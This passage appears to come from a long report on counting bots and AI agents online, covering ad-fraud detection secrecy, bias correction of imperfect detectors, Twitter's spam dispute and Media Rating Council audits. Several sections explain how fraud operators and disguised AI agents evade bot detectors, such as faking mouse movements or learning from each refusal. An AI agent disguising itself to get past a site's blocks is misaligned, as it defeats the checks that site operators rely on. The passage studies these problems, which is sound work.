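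- Only authorised staff may see the detection rules and the data behind them.
- Clients normally see sophisticated invalid traffic as one total for a campaign.
- Measurement organisations may give new clients less detailed figures until they have some confidence in them.
- If a client places the measurement tag on only part of its traffic, the organisation has to ask why, because the client may be testing what gets flagged.
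- Only vetted clients should see decision rates, since a low rate shows where detection is weak.

The council's later request for figures on each site or app conflicts with some of this. Buyers need those figures to avoid bad sites, but an operator who controls many sites would learn more from them than from a single campaign total.

Google and White Ops followed the same approach on a larger scale with 3ve. They expected that blocking its known addresses would interrupt it only briefly, so they spent months mapping it while trying not to alert its operators. They also recruited 15 other major companies and passed their findings to law enforcement. When the group acted, bid requests from the botnet fell close to zero within 18 hours. Google and White Ops say they protected their own customers during the investigation, but advertisers who relied on other companies may have kept paying.

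### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check detection methods that companies keep secret. If one company finds 2 percent of a website's traffic invalid and another finds 12 percent, a buyer cannot tell whether the first is missing bots or the second is excluding real people, even if both companies are honest. A dishonest or careless company can also use the need for secrecy as an excuse to avoid awkward questions.

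Publishers bear much of the cost. A news site that loses an advertiser over flagged traffic, as Salon did, can ask the detection company to explain the finding and can challenge it. But the Media Rating Council forbids answers that would compromise the detection method, so the publisher may have to dispute evidence it cannot examine.

To limit the damage from this secrecy, the Media Rating Council requires a company that withholds information to be able to show an auditor evidence that releasing it would help fraudsters. It also encourages companies to let clients inspect results in person or through some other secure arrangement. Auditors can examine the detection code itself, but their detailed findings are confidential too, so most people can't check the detector and have to trust the audit. The council does not claim that accredited companies catch everything, and considers it "very likely"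 that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic goes undetected. Its usual threshold for "material" is 5 percent.

Daswani and Stoppelman argued for more openness. They published details of how Clickbot.A worked, including source code from its control server, because they thought it would help other researchers build better defences. Google and White Ops published a long technical account of 3ve, but left out what they considered too sensitive and offered to discuss some of it privately.

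These reports mostly disclose the criminals' methods, which the criminals already know. Disclosing a detector's methods is riskier, but the risk falls once operators have learned to fake the signal it relies on. A company could keep its current rules private and publish its retired ones, with the number of visits each removed and how often it was wrong. Outsiders could then judge the company's past work, though they would still have to trust its current figures.

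### When customers' agents hide too

In advertising, software posing as a person was usually good evidence of bad intent. A disguised AI agent is much weaker evidence, because many websites block agents, and a customer may need a disguised one to make an ordinary purchase, such as a pair of shoes.

People also have reasons to pose as agents, as some did on Moltbook. If shops begin to offer agents a faster checkout or better prices, some shoppers will presumably use software that claims to be an agent. If advertisers agree to pay for "trusted agents", as DoubleVerify's chief executive has suggested, fraud operators would have a reason to fake them, just as they had a reason to fake televisions.

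Hardly anyone in advertising gained by making a person look like a bot, so disguise mostly pushed the count of bots down. With agents, disguise can push the count either way. A shop might have 10,000 visits, 1,000 of them from agents. If 300 of those agents pass for people and 200 visits from people are labeled as agents, the shop counts 900 agents. That is close to the true number, but the shop has misclassified 500 visits. If the shop then starts blocking agents and 800 of the 1,000 agents learn to pass for people, the count falls to 400. A researcher who didn't know about the block might conclude that interest in agents had collapsed.

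General-purpose agents also make it easier for automated traffic to look human. Methbot's operators had to build their own fake browsing and obtain hundreds of thousands of IP addresses, and 3ve's had to maintain malware on people's computers. An agent in a customer's own browser already has a real device and a residential IP address. It can also handle a page that no programmer prepared it for.

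Many AI agents can still be detected by their lack of mouse movements, but this signal may not last. Methbot was faking mouse movements ten years ago because doing so was profitable, whereas most agent makers have had little reason to. That will change if shops begin refusing visitors without natural mouse movements.

Ad prices still put some limit on the use of AI models in ad fraud. At $4 per thousand impressions, the publisher in the earlier example earns about a quarter of a cent for each one, so an operator who ran a model on every fake page view would lose money unless the model cost less than that. It would probably be cheaper to have a model write an ordinary bot and repair it when it failed. A customer's agent has no such limit, since a person who saves half an hour of shopping may be willing to pay for the computing.

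AI agents also make purchases a weaker sign that a person visited a page. Ad networks could treat a sale as a sign that a real person had arrived, at least until ZeroAccess began redirecting real people. An agent's order is a real sale to a real customer, but it does not show that a person visited the page.

The rule against blocking visitors on arrival can still help someone who only wants to count agents. A researcher can record visits and classify them later without refusing anyone, so agents' makers get no hint about which signals identified them. A shop that wants to keep agents out can't do this, because it has to refuse them. Cloudflare both counts and blocks agents, and an agent's maker can learn from each refusal how to avoid the next one. Changes made to avoid blocking would also make Cloudflare's counts less reliable.

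A detector may stop working if its rules are public, but secrecy is harder to justify for a public statistic than for an advertiser's bill, because a statistical agency is normally expected to explain how it reached its figures. Unlike botnet investigators, however, the agency knows which companies are behind the main agents and can ask them for their own counts.

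## Estimating a total from an imperfect detector

Until the companies behind the agents supply such counts, anyone who wants a total has to start from a detector's results. The detector will have missed some agents, flagged some people by mistake and left some visits undecided. Arithmetic can correct for the missed agents and wrongly flagged people if someone has measured how often each error happens, but it can't determine whether the undecided visits came from agents or people.

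### Visits that nobody could judge

The Media Rating Council's 2020 standard works through a campaign of 100 impressions. The detection company receives all the information it needs for 80 of them. It receives partial information for another 10 and can show that this is enough to judge 5 of those. It receives nothing for the last 10. The company has judged 85 impressions, a decision rate of 85 percent, and reports the other 15 as unknown.

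The company must calculate its rate of invalid traffic from the 85 alone. If 17 of the 85 are invalid, it reports 20 percent. Applying that rate to the whole campaign would give 20 invalid impressions, but the true number could be anywhere from 17, if all the unknown impressions are valid, to 32, if none are.

The unknown visits may have a higher or lower fraud rate than the rest. Some are obscured by privacy limits, and others come from malware that stops the detection code from running properly, a technique described in the *2018-2019 Bot Baseline* (2019) by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) and White Ops. If the number of ads served is consistently much larger than the number the detector recorded, and advertisers have ruled out an error, the report advises them to treat the difference as invalid.

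A company may also save effort by checking only a sample of visits and leaving the rest unjudged. The Media Rating Council permits this but prefers a decision on every impression. It discourages fixed patterns, such as checking every tenth impression, because a fraud operator could discover the pattern and use bots for the unchecked impressions. Companies that sample must publish the sampling error and explain it in non-technical language.

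### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Medical researchers have long used imperfect tests to estimate how many people are ill. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and explains how to adjust it. The same adjustment works for estimating the share of online activity that comes from AI agents.

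It needs two measures of the detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true agents that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of other visits that it correctly leaves unflagged. Some flagged visits are agents and some are mistakes, so:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

flagged share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

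Subtracting the last term from both sides and then dividing gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a shop records 1,000,000 sessions and its detector can judge 85 percent of them, or 850,000. It flags 10 percent of those, or 85,000. Earlier tests put its sensitivity at 0.60 and its specificity at 0.98. The corrected share is (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.08 / 0.58, or 13.8 percent. That makes about 117,000 agent sessions, and the numbers fit together as follows:

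| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 70,300 | 46,900 | 117,200 |
| Other visits | 14,700 | 718,100 | 732,800 |
| All judged sessions | 85,000 | 765,000 | 850,000 |

The missed agents make up 5.5 percent of the judged sessions. In an ad campaign, an error that large would exceed the Media Rating Council's usual 5 percent threshold.

The shop still has 150,000 sessions that its detector could not judge. Agents made 11.7 percent of all sessions if none of these came from agents, and 26.7 percent if all of them did. That gap of 15 percentage points remains however accurate the detector is on the other sessions.

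The result also depends heavily on specificity. The next table keeps the flagged share at 10 percent and the sensitivity at 0.60:

| Specificity | Corrected share of judged sessions | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16.7% | 141,700 |
| 0.98 | 13.8% | 117,200 |
| 0.95 | 9.1% | 77,300 |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.85 | −11.1% | Impossible |

At a specificity of 0.90, the detector wrongly flags one ordinary visit in ten, so 850,000 visits with no agents would produce all 85,000 flags. At 0.85, they would produce 127,500, more than the shop saw. A negative estimate of agent visits therefore means at least one input is wrong. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suggest using such contradictions to rule out impossible error rates.

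The correction fails when sensitivity equals 1 minus specificity, because the denominator is then zero. Choudhary and colleagues built a detector based on the straightness of the cursor's path. It flagged every visitor, so its sensitivity was 1 and its specificity 0. It would flag 100 percent of a site's visitors whether none or all of them were agents.

Specificity matters most when agents are rare, as they still seem to be on most websites. If 1,000 of 100,000 visits come from agents, the detector in the example flags 600 of them and wrongly flags 1,980 other visits. More than three-quarters of its flags are wrong, and the raw count is about two and a half times the true one.

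Errors can also cancel out, as they nearly did for the shop in the earlier example that counted 900 agents instead of 1,000. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) studied security flaws in skills, the add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. Its classifier flagged 26.1 percent of skills as vulnerable. After correction for the classifier's sensitivity of 82.5 percent and specificity of 94.2 percent, the figure was 26.5 percent. The two figures are close because, at those rates, in every 1,000 skills the classifier would miss about 46 vulnerable ones and wrongly flag about 43 sound ones.

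The correction cannot give a useful estimate when the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check had caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure, and in one batch it flagged no failures. That batch may have contained no failures, or the check may have been unable to recognise them.

### How far to trust the corrected figure

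Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Someone has to run known agents and known people past the detector and count its mistakes, and a small test gives only a rough answer. If F is the flagged share, P the corrected share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

[F(1 − F)/n + Se(1 − Se)P²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − P)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

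In the formula, n is the number of sessions in the main count, m the number of known agents in the test and r the number of known non-agents. Suppose the shop's detector flagged 120 of 200 known agents and 10 of 500 known people. The formula gives a 95 percent range of about 11.4 to 16.2 percent, or 97,000 to 138,000 sessions. This range does not account for the undecided sessions.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 700 test visits. The 850,000 sessions in the main count contribute about 0.2 percent of the variance, so another year of traffic would hardly narrow the range. Ten times as many test visits would narrow it to between 13.0 and 14.6 percent. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) makes the same general point that, for surveys of past infection, a larger validation study can sometimes help more than a larger survey.

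An HIV survey analysed by Edwards and colleagues shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on a few test subjects. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3 percent. Correcting for the test's errors reduced this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to almost 10 percent. The estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected figure would have been 5.7 percent if none of them had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

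Repeating the calculation with varied inputs can carry this uncertainty through to the final result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the model GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The researchers checked the model against 164 pairs before applying the correction to 65,704. They then repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of papers and new plausible error rates, and used the spread of the results as their margin of error.

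That procedure still treats sensitivity and specificity as constant across all 65,704 pairs, which the paper lists as a limitation. This assumption is doubtful for agents. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of agents that run in the cloud and 30 percent of those on customers' own computers. A test with equal numbers of each gives a sensitivity of 0.60. If four-fifths of the shop's agents run on customers' computers, the real sensitivity is 0.42, and the corrected share becomes 0.08 / 0.40, or 20 percent. The estimate from the same data would then be 170,000 agent sessions instead of 117,000.

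The one-in-five figure in *Catching One in Five* is the share of failure patterns that the check could recognise, but the correction needs the share of individual failures. Similarly, if a detector recognises six of the ten leading agent products, but those six make only a tenth of all agent sessions, its sensitivity per session is at most 0.10, not 0.60.

### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Applying two detectors to the same traffic allows a similar estimate without a separate test of their sensitivity.

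Suppose detector A flags 60,000 sessions, detector B flags 50,000, and 40,000 sessions appear on both lists. A has found 80 percent of the agent sessions that B found. If A finds the rest at the same rate, its 60,000 sessions are 80 percent of the total, so the total is 75,000. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same result. Together the detectors flagged 70,000 different sessions, so they missed an estimated 5,000.

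Estimating a total from the overlap between two detectors works only if being caught by one does not make an agent more likely to be caught by the other. The advertising industry deliberately breaks this condition by having companies filter with shared lists. When two companies identify a declared crawler from the same list, their detections are not independent, so the overlap is little help in estimating how many agents both miss.

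Suppose 30,000 of the 40,000 shared sessions came from agents on a common list. Setting these aside leaves 30,000 sessions flagged by A, 20,000 by B and 10,000 by both. The shortcut now gives 60,000 unlisted agents. Adding back the 30,000 listed ones gives a total of 90,000, so the first estimate was 15,000 too low. The new total still leaves out any agents that both detectors are certain to miss, which may include some that work inside a shopper's own browser. If there were 40,000 of those, the true total would be 130,000, but neither estimate would change.

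False flags can instead make the estimate too high. If 5,000 of A's flags and 5,000 of B's were mistakes, and no mistake appeared on both lists, only 55,000 and 45,000 would be real. The total would then be about 62,000. Anyone using this method would have to check a sample of the flags that only one detector raised. Both companies would also have to record sessions in a way that allows their lists to be matched, which competitors may be reluctant to do.

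### Learning the error rates

To measure sensitivity, a tester needs visits known to be invalid or known to come from agents. Advertising researchers have obtained such visits by placing ads that no interested person would click, buying fake visitors, and running bots themselves.

*Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads* (Haddadi, 2010) proposed decoy ads as a defence against click fraud, and *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2012) used similar ads to measure it. Dave, Guha and Zhang posed as three advertisers on ten ad networks and ran 216 ads, half of which consisted of five random words from an English dictionary. A curious person might occasionally click on such an ad, but in the celebrity campaign, no visitor who clicked on one both stayed for 15 seconds and moved the mouse five times.

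The nonsense ads drew about 30,000 clicks and cost the researchers about $1,000. The researchers investigated 26 percent of the clicks from reputable networks by hand and found them all fraudulent, but the networks had declined to charge for only 6 to 20 percent of the clicks. If every click on the nonsense ads was invalid, the networks' sensitivity was 6 to 20 percent. If only the proven 26 percent were invalid, the networks could have caught at most about a quarter to three-quarters of them. The sensitivity estimate therefore depends on how sure the tester is that no genuine users clicked.

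The researchers also wanted to estimate how much of the traffic to a normal ad was genuine, where they could not judge each click. They sent some visitors straight to the advertiser's page and others through an extra step, such as a five-second wait or a link. Someone who had clicked by accident, or a bot, was less likely to get through. With invented numbers, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Of 10,000 visitors sent straight to the page, 300 behave in a way that proves their interest, for example by buying something.
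2. Another 2,000 visitors reach the page through the extra step. The nonsense ad, shown equally often, sends 400 through the same step, so about 1,600 of the 2,000 are genuine.
3. Of those 1,600, 120 prove their interest, a rate of 7.5 percent.
4. If genuine visitors who come directly prove their interest at the same rate, the 300 in the first step imply 4,000 genuine visitors. The other 6,000 clicks, or 60 percent, are invalid.

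The method needs no cooperation from the ad network, but it annoys real customers and takes time. Dave and colleagues found that the estimates stabilized only after about 25 proven visitors had arrived by each route. On the mobile networks, their campaign drew fewer than 20 after more than a month, even when five seconds on the page counted as proof. On one of those networks, people clicked on the nonsense ad as often as on the real one, and the network charged for most of the clicks.

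Springborn and Barford (2013), in *Impression Fraud in Online Advertising via Pay-Per-View Networks*, bought invalid traffic for three news websites that they had built and kept out of search engines. The sites had no natural audience, so they knew that the visits were bought. They ordered 110,000 visits from five sellers for about $230 and received 69,567. One seller delivered a single visit out of 20,000, while another sent more than the researchers had ordered.

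Most of the traffic came from real people's browsers. Other websites had opened the test pages in windows hidden behind the one in use, and one seller's code loaded eleven pages at a time, ten of them in frames with no height. Only 0.97 percent of the addresses appeared on public lists of malicious sources, so a detector that relied on those lists would have missed almost all of the traffic. Checking frame size would have caught far more, because 46.5 percent of the ad views the researchers measured had a height or width of zero.

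The Media Rating Council allows measurement organisations to buy suspect traffic for tests like this, provided they remove all of it from bills and reported figures. This approach is limited because testers can buy only what is on sale. According to ANA and White Ops, some sellers used to sort bots by which companies' filters they could pass, and by 2019 the better bots had moved to invitation-only forums. A detector that catches cheap traffic from an open website may do worse against an operator who keeps the best bots for private use.

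Known agents are easier to obtain, since anyone can subscribe to them. Adalytics used crawlers' records to test advertising detectors, and a shop could do something similar by sending agents through its checkout at recorded times. The tester has to vary the agent, its settings and the kind of connection, and repeat the test when an agent's maker changes the software. To get a single sensitivity figure, the tester also has to weight each type by its share of real agent traffic, which is close to the number the shop was trying to find. A provider's user figures could help set the weights.

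Measuring specificity requires visits from known humans who resemble the shop's real customers, including phone users and people who navigate by keyboard. The test also has to be large. If a detector flags none of 300 people, it could still falsely flag about 1 percent of people in general. On a site where 1 percent of visits come from agents, that rate would produce more false flags than true ones at a sensitivity of 0.60. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 people with no false flags.

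### Why estimates of ad-fraud losses disagree

Published estimates of the money lost to ad fraud usually omit these error rates, and they differ widely in what they cover. In 2019 ANA and White Ops projected global losses of $5.8 billion for that year. Kotila, Cuevas Rumin and Dhar (2016) had predicted more than $50 billion by 2025 in their *Compendium of ad fraud knowledge for media investors*, written for the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA). Juniper Research, a market forecaster, expected $100 billion by 2023, according to an ANA article that Adalytics quotes.

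To reach the $5.8 billion figure, White Ops examined 27 billion impressions that 50 ANA members bought in August and September 2018. It estimated the share of sophisticated invalid traffic in each category and applied those rates to worldwide spending. The total excludes search, social media and fraud that advertisers had not paid for.

Some of its choices probably made the figure too low. Ninety percent of the participants already used accredited fraud detection, so they were probably better protected than the average advertiser. White Ops could run its most thorough test on fewer than half of the impressions it observed. It is harder to tell which way the company's commercial interest might have biased this figure than its first projection, because a decline after advertisers bought protection is also good publicity. Its chief executive, Michael Tiffany, had told AdExchanger that rivals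 with higher estimates were "not scientists" and were just marketing their products.

Kotila and colleagues reached the WFA's $50 billion figure by assuming that fraud would take 10 percent of all digital advertising spending in 2025, using the upper end of a $400 billion to $500 billion forecast. They calculated that fraud would take $140 billion if the rate were 30 percent. The earlier findings they cited ranged from 2 to 90 percent, and they recognised this as a sign that nobody could measure the overall rate. Their list of evidence mixed shares of clicks, shares of all web traffic and an annual growth rate, so its entries could not be compared.

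Two estimates of ad-fraud losses for 2017 show how much the definition matters. ANA and White Ops projected $6.5 billion, while the verification company Adloox estimated $16.4 billion. Axios' *Almost 20% of digital ad spending could be wasted* (2017) reports that Adloox's figure was a fifth of the $82 billion spent worldwide on digital ads. According to Netimperative (2017), Adloox had examined bid requests as well as impressions. This could explain part of the gap, because buyers reject some bid requests from bots.

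ANA and White Ops found that fraud attempts made up 20 to 35 percent of ad impressions in 2018 and 2019, though advertisers paid for far fewer fraudulent ones. Suppose bots generate 25 of every 100 ad impressions offered for sale, and filters and refunds save advertisers from paying for 20 of those. An accurate study could then report 25 percent if it counted attempts, or about 6 percent (5 of 80) if it counted only the impressions advertisers paid for.

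| Estimate | Loss | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANA and White Ops | $5.8 billion | 2019 | Sophisticated invalid traffic that advertisers paid for, without search and social media |
| Adloox | $16.4 billion | 2017 | A fifth of all digital advertising |
| Juniper Research | $100 billion | 2023 | Forecast of all ad fraud |
| Kotila and colleagues | $50 billion to $140 billion | 2025 | 10 or 30 percent of projected digital advertising |

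Later evidence does not support the steepest forecasts. ANA and White Ops' estimate fell by 11 percent between 2017 and 2019, while digital advertising grew by 25 percent. TAG's *2025 European Ad Fraud Savings Report* (2025) credits the industry's standards with preventing €3.45 billion of losses in Europe in 2023, 69 percent of what TAG thinks would otherwise have been lost. That implies actual losses of about €1.55 billion. If Juniper's $100 billion had been right for the same year, Europe would have accounted for less than 2 percent of the world's losses, which is hard to believe unless the two figures counted different things. TAG's savings figure also needs caution, because it depends on an assumption about losses without the standards, and TAG runs a certification programme that the report credits.

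Companies that sell ad-fraud protection still disagree about the size of losses in 2025. Spider Labs' *As AI Ad Buying Expands, Global Fraud Losses Hit $32.6 Billion* (2026) draws on more than 6 billion clicks. Tanzako's *Report Warns Digital Advertising Could Lose $63 Billion To Invalid Traffic* (2026) reports a forecast almost twice as high. The WFA's $50 billion falls between them, but that is weak support for a figure that began as an assumption. Neither newer figure comes with the sensitivity, specificity and decision rate that a reader would need to correct it.

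### Twitter's 5 percent

A 2022 dispute over fake accounts centered on similar questions. In April, Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. In its first-quarter report to the US securities regulator, Twitter estimated that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of its 229 million "monetizable" daily users, meaning people who used Twitter on a given day through services able to show them ads. In May, Musk said the deal was on hold until he saw support for the 5 percent figure, and in July he tried to withdraw.

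Human reviewers produced Twitter's estimate by judging about 100 accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter, chosen at random from its daily users. The accuracy of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size, although critics thought this sample absurdly small for a service with 229 million users. If 5 percent of the sampled accounts are spam, the sampling error is about half a percentage point either way for a quarter's 9,000 accounts and more than 4 points for a single day's 100.

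Musk proposed checking 100 followers of Twitter's own account. That sample would have been too small, and those followers were not a random selection of daily users. Some of them might not have opened Twitter for years, so the company would not have counted them as daily users.

Sampling error also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers correctly identified every real user but caught only half of the spam accounts, a finding of 4 percent would mean a true share of 8 percent. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief executive, said that reviewers relied on private data such as IP addresses and phone numbers, and that outsiders could not reproduce the estimate without them. His point about accuracy was reasonable, but it also meant that the public had to trust the company about its reviewers' error rate.

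Musk's lawyers countered with an analysis using Botometer, a tool that scores accounts on their public activity, and alleged that a third of "visible" accounts were false or spam. Twitter replied that the same tool had once rated Musk's account as probably a bot. The two sides were also using different denominators. Suppose a service has 200 million daily accounts, and 50 million of them post, including 10 million spam accounts. Spam is then 5 percent of daily accounts and 20 percent of visible ones.

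A detector of automation would have miscounted spam on Twitter even if it made no errors, because Twitter allowed some automated accounts, such as those posting weather reports, and a person could run a spam account by hand. Twitter's total number of active users was also too high. In April 2022 the company admitted that for three years it had counted several linked accounts as active when their owner had used only one, which added 1.9 million users to the figure for the last quarter of 2021.

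Musk completed the purchase in October 2022 at the original price, before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on the 5 percent.

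## Auditing and accrediting the organisations that count

Twitter and Musk could not settle their argument over the 5 percent because only Twitter could see the data behind it. An independent auditor could have examined that data in confidence and reported whether the company counted accounts the way it claimed to. American broadcasters set up such a system in the 1960s, after a long dispute about the size of radio and television audiences, and the advertising industry now uses it for online counts too.

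### From a congressional hearing to a private audit

Ratings are estimates of how many people watch or listen to a programme, and they largely determine what advertisers pay. In the 1950s, competing companies often gave the same station very different ratings. *Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988) describes two plans by trade groups to test the companies' methods, neither of which went ahead. In December 1962 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Nielsen and two other major rating companies to stop misrepresenting the accuracy of their figures.

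Representative Oren Harris of Arkansas then held 30 days of public hearings in 1963 and 1964. Some of the smaller companies could not show that they had surveyed anyone. Time reported that a Kansas City firm had sold 500 reports in a year and advertised a staff of experienced verifiers, editors and tabulators, but its staff was one woman, who also did the bookkeeping. The firm could not produce its records. Another company, Videodex, claimed to collect thousands of diaries from television owners but could not show investigators a single one. An inspector with the right to see the files could have discovered this without statistical training.

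In its January 1966 report, Harris's committee advised against a law on ratings. It thought a statute would burden the government and probably achieve no more than effective regulation by the industry. But it did not expect rating companies to regulate themselves willingly, and it wanted Congress to keep watching.

By then the broadcasters had set up the Broadcast Rating Council, which later became the Media Rating Council. According to Weekly Television Digest (1963), Nielsen approved the plan only with reservations and favoured the audits alone. The Justice Department reviewed the arrangement in July 1964 and found no breach of antitrust law.

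The council's first minimum standards took effect in March 1964. The rules listed in the trade magazine Sponsor (1964) mostly concerned records and supervision. A rating company had to record every attempt to reach a household, including refusals and substitutions, and keep the records for 12 months. Interviewers signed certificates for their work, and both interviewers and supervisors faced unpredictable spot checks. If a meter showed a television on all night, someone had to query the reading in writing. A company that broke the rules could lose the council's seal.

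The Kansas City firm would have failed at once. But a company could follow all these rules and still be wrong if, for example, the households that refused its diaries watched different programmes from those that accepted them.

### How a product earns accreditation

Participation is still voluntary. Suppose a verification company wants accreditation for its count of valid impressions in mobile apps. The process runs roughly as follows:

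1. The company discloses its full method to the council and agrees to meet the standards, undergo annual audits and pay for them. A company new to the process can begin with a pre-audit and keep the findings between itself, the accountants and the council's staff.
2. The council chooses and hires an accounting firm.
3. The accountants check the company's documentation, its computer controls and its detection code, and test how the system handles real data. They also examine outside suppliers that do part of the work.
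4. The company reads a draft of the audit report and responds to the findings.
5. A committee of council members discusses the report with the auditor, hears a recommendation from the council's staff and votes.
6. The council's executive director passes the result to a larger committee and then to the board, which makes the final decision.

The audited company pays for its audit, but under the Media Rating Council's *Engagement of Independent CPAs* (2008), only the council may select the accounting firm, which must be independent of the service it audits. *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009), given to a House committee, states that the council collects only the direct cost of the audit and is funded by its members' dues. Ivie runs the council and had an interest in defending it, but the arrangement does remove an obvious conflict, because the company cannot pick a lenient accountant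 or drop one who reports bad news.

AdExchanger's *An Update On Nielsen's Re-Accreditation Journey And What's Next For The MRC* puts the cost of the audit in the tens of thousands of dollars, while Rijo reports that large companies can pay hundreds of thousands.

The reviewers are broadcasters, publishers, advertisers and agencies that use the figures. Companies that produce ratings cannot join. A member with a vested interest in a decision may attend the meeting but not vote. The council does not treat being a customer as a conflict, and MediaPost's *Measurement Quality Through Accreditation* acknowledges that many committee members may be clients of the company under review. Clients know the product well, but publishers gain from a high count and advertisers from a low one, so the committee needs members from both groups.

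The group of people and firms involved in these audits is also small. Before Ivie took over the council in 2000, he was a partner at Ernst & Young and managed its audits for the council, according to Next TV's *Media Rating Council Gives CEO George Ivie New Deal Through 2027*. In 2009 Ernst & Young still conducted all the council's audits of services that relied on samples or surveys.

Accreditation applies to a particular metric in a particular environment, not to a whole company. Integral Ad Science, for example, is accredited for impressions, viewable impressions and invalid traffic on Amazon's DSP, but that accreditation does not cover its figures for other platforms. In mid-2026 about 110 products had the council's accreditation.

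The audit reports, which can run to 400 pages, stay confidential among the members, the accountants and the audited company. Outsiders learn only the decision, though customers also receive a description of the method and its limitations.

Taking accreditation away is harder than granting it. According to AdExchanger, Ivie said in an online seminar that there is little willingness to withdraw it, because doing so devalues the figures people trade on. The council did suspend Nielsen's accreditation for broadcast and cable television in September 2021, after the Video Advertising Bureau, which represents networks and cable companies, accused Nielsen of undercounting. Fortune (2022) reports that Nielsen admitted to undercounting viewers by 1 to 6 percent. The bureau's head put the networks' losses at $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion. The networks wanted a higher count, but Nielsen's admission supported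 their complaint.

In March 2026 the council publicly criticised irregular estimates in Nielsen's newer system, including a 10 percent fall in impressions among adults aged 25 to 54, but left the system accredited while requiring fixes, according to The Desk's *Media Ratings Council questions Nielsen's revised audience estimates* (2026).

Losing accreditation does less harm to a company whose customers have no alternative. At a 2005 U.S. Senate hearing, the sponsor of a bill to give the council enforcement power called Nielsen "the only game in town". Congress did not pass the bill. An AI provider would be in an even stronger position, because nobody else holds its logs.

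### What an accredited detector has to do

For online counts, auditors also apply the Media Rating Council's invalid-traffic standard. It requires a data-quality office whose work is separate from collecting, processing, reporting and selling the data. Its head must be senior enough to change a client's report. Otherwise a sales manager afraid of losing a publisher could persuade an analyst to drop an awkward finding.

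The company must keep evidence for every detection rule and reassess its risks at least once a year, separately for websites, apps and internet-connected televisions. If it uses machine learning, it must test each model on data it did not use for training. The council also recommends that trained reviewers check some of the model's decisions, and expects the company to update the model with their findings at least several times a year.

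The council's usual 5 percent threshold applies to missed and wrongly removed impressions added together. If a detector misses 3 percent of impressions and wrongly removes another 3 percent, the total looks right but the combined error is 6 percent. At $4 per thousand impressions, 5 percent is worth $200 in a campaign of a million impressions and $200,000 in a campaign of a billion, so auditors can agree on a lower threshold for very large campaigns. In unusual cases, a company can justify a higher threshold if it has evidence and keeps it for the auditors.

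Some clients may be fraud operators who want to learn what the detector catches. Before accepting a client, the detection company has to consider whether the client is a real business, who runs it, and whether its revenue could plausibly support its spending. Repeated requests for trials without a contract are a warning sign. The company can also compare tagged impressions with the total from the client's ad server, which would show whether the client is tagging only part of its traffic.

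When a company discovers a new kind of invalid traffic, it must also check whether it missed that traffic earlier. If it finishes developing a new filter on 20 June, it has to apply the filter to at least the previous 14 days, back to 6 June, provided it still has suitable data, and tell buyers and sellers about any material error. If a bot had been active since March, more than two months of its traffic in short campaigns could go uncorrected. The council expects a longer review for long campaigns, and a client can waive the review as an exception to the usual contract.

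A publisher that disputes a result should first raise it informally, ideally during the first fifth of the campaign. If that fails, it can file a formal request with records broken down by site, device and time, and the council suggests allowing 30 days to resolve it. The parties can then ask the council for a non-binding opinion. This procedure covers only differences between audited sources, so a small publisher with only its own server logs may not be able to use it.

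The reporting rules help explain some disagreements between companies. Suppose a campaign has 1,000,000 gross impressions. One company removes 60,000 as general invalid traffic, leaving 940,000 net, and another 50,000 as sophisticated invalid traffic, leaving 890,000 total net. A second company's net figure should also be close to 940,000, because both have to apply the same routine checks. If its total net is 920,000, the 30,000 gap probably comes from differences in their private methods. Blocking bots before the sale can also shrink the gross figure, so companies that do this must disclose the effect if it is material.

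TAG, the anti-fraud body that keeps the list of data-centre addresses, certifies companies' anti-fraud practices. Advertisers, exchanges and publishers can earn its seal, as well as measurement companies. TAG has allowed companies to qualify either by attesting to their own compliance or by hiring an outside validator. An exchange with the seal has committed to certain precautions, but the seal does not show that its impression count is accurate. The Media Rating Council treats TAG's certification as one sign that a prospective client is legitimate, alongside details such as a known address and a tax number.

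### Auditing a count of agent orders

Suppose an AI provider announces that its agents placed 2 million orders in October. Before an auditor could check this, the provider would have to specify which products and countries the figure covered and whether it included cancelled orders. Accreditation would then apply only to that figure, not to the provider's claims about users or spending.

The auditor could draw 1,000 of the 2 million orders at random and ask the shops to confirm them. Suppose 30 had failed at the payment stage and another 20 were the provider's own tests. The sample's error rate would be 5 percent, the council's usual threshold, but with a sample of this size the true rate could be anywhere from a little under 4 percent to more than 6. The auditor would need a larger sample to know whether the error was material.

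An auditor who checks only counted orders cannot find the ones the provider missed. The auditor would therefore also look for purchases in a random sample of sessions from the raw logs, including sessions the provider had not counted as orders. The provider would have to give access to all its logs, not just those it had chosen for the audit. Anthropic's July search for security incidents missed one because the relevant transcripts were not in the set it searched.

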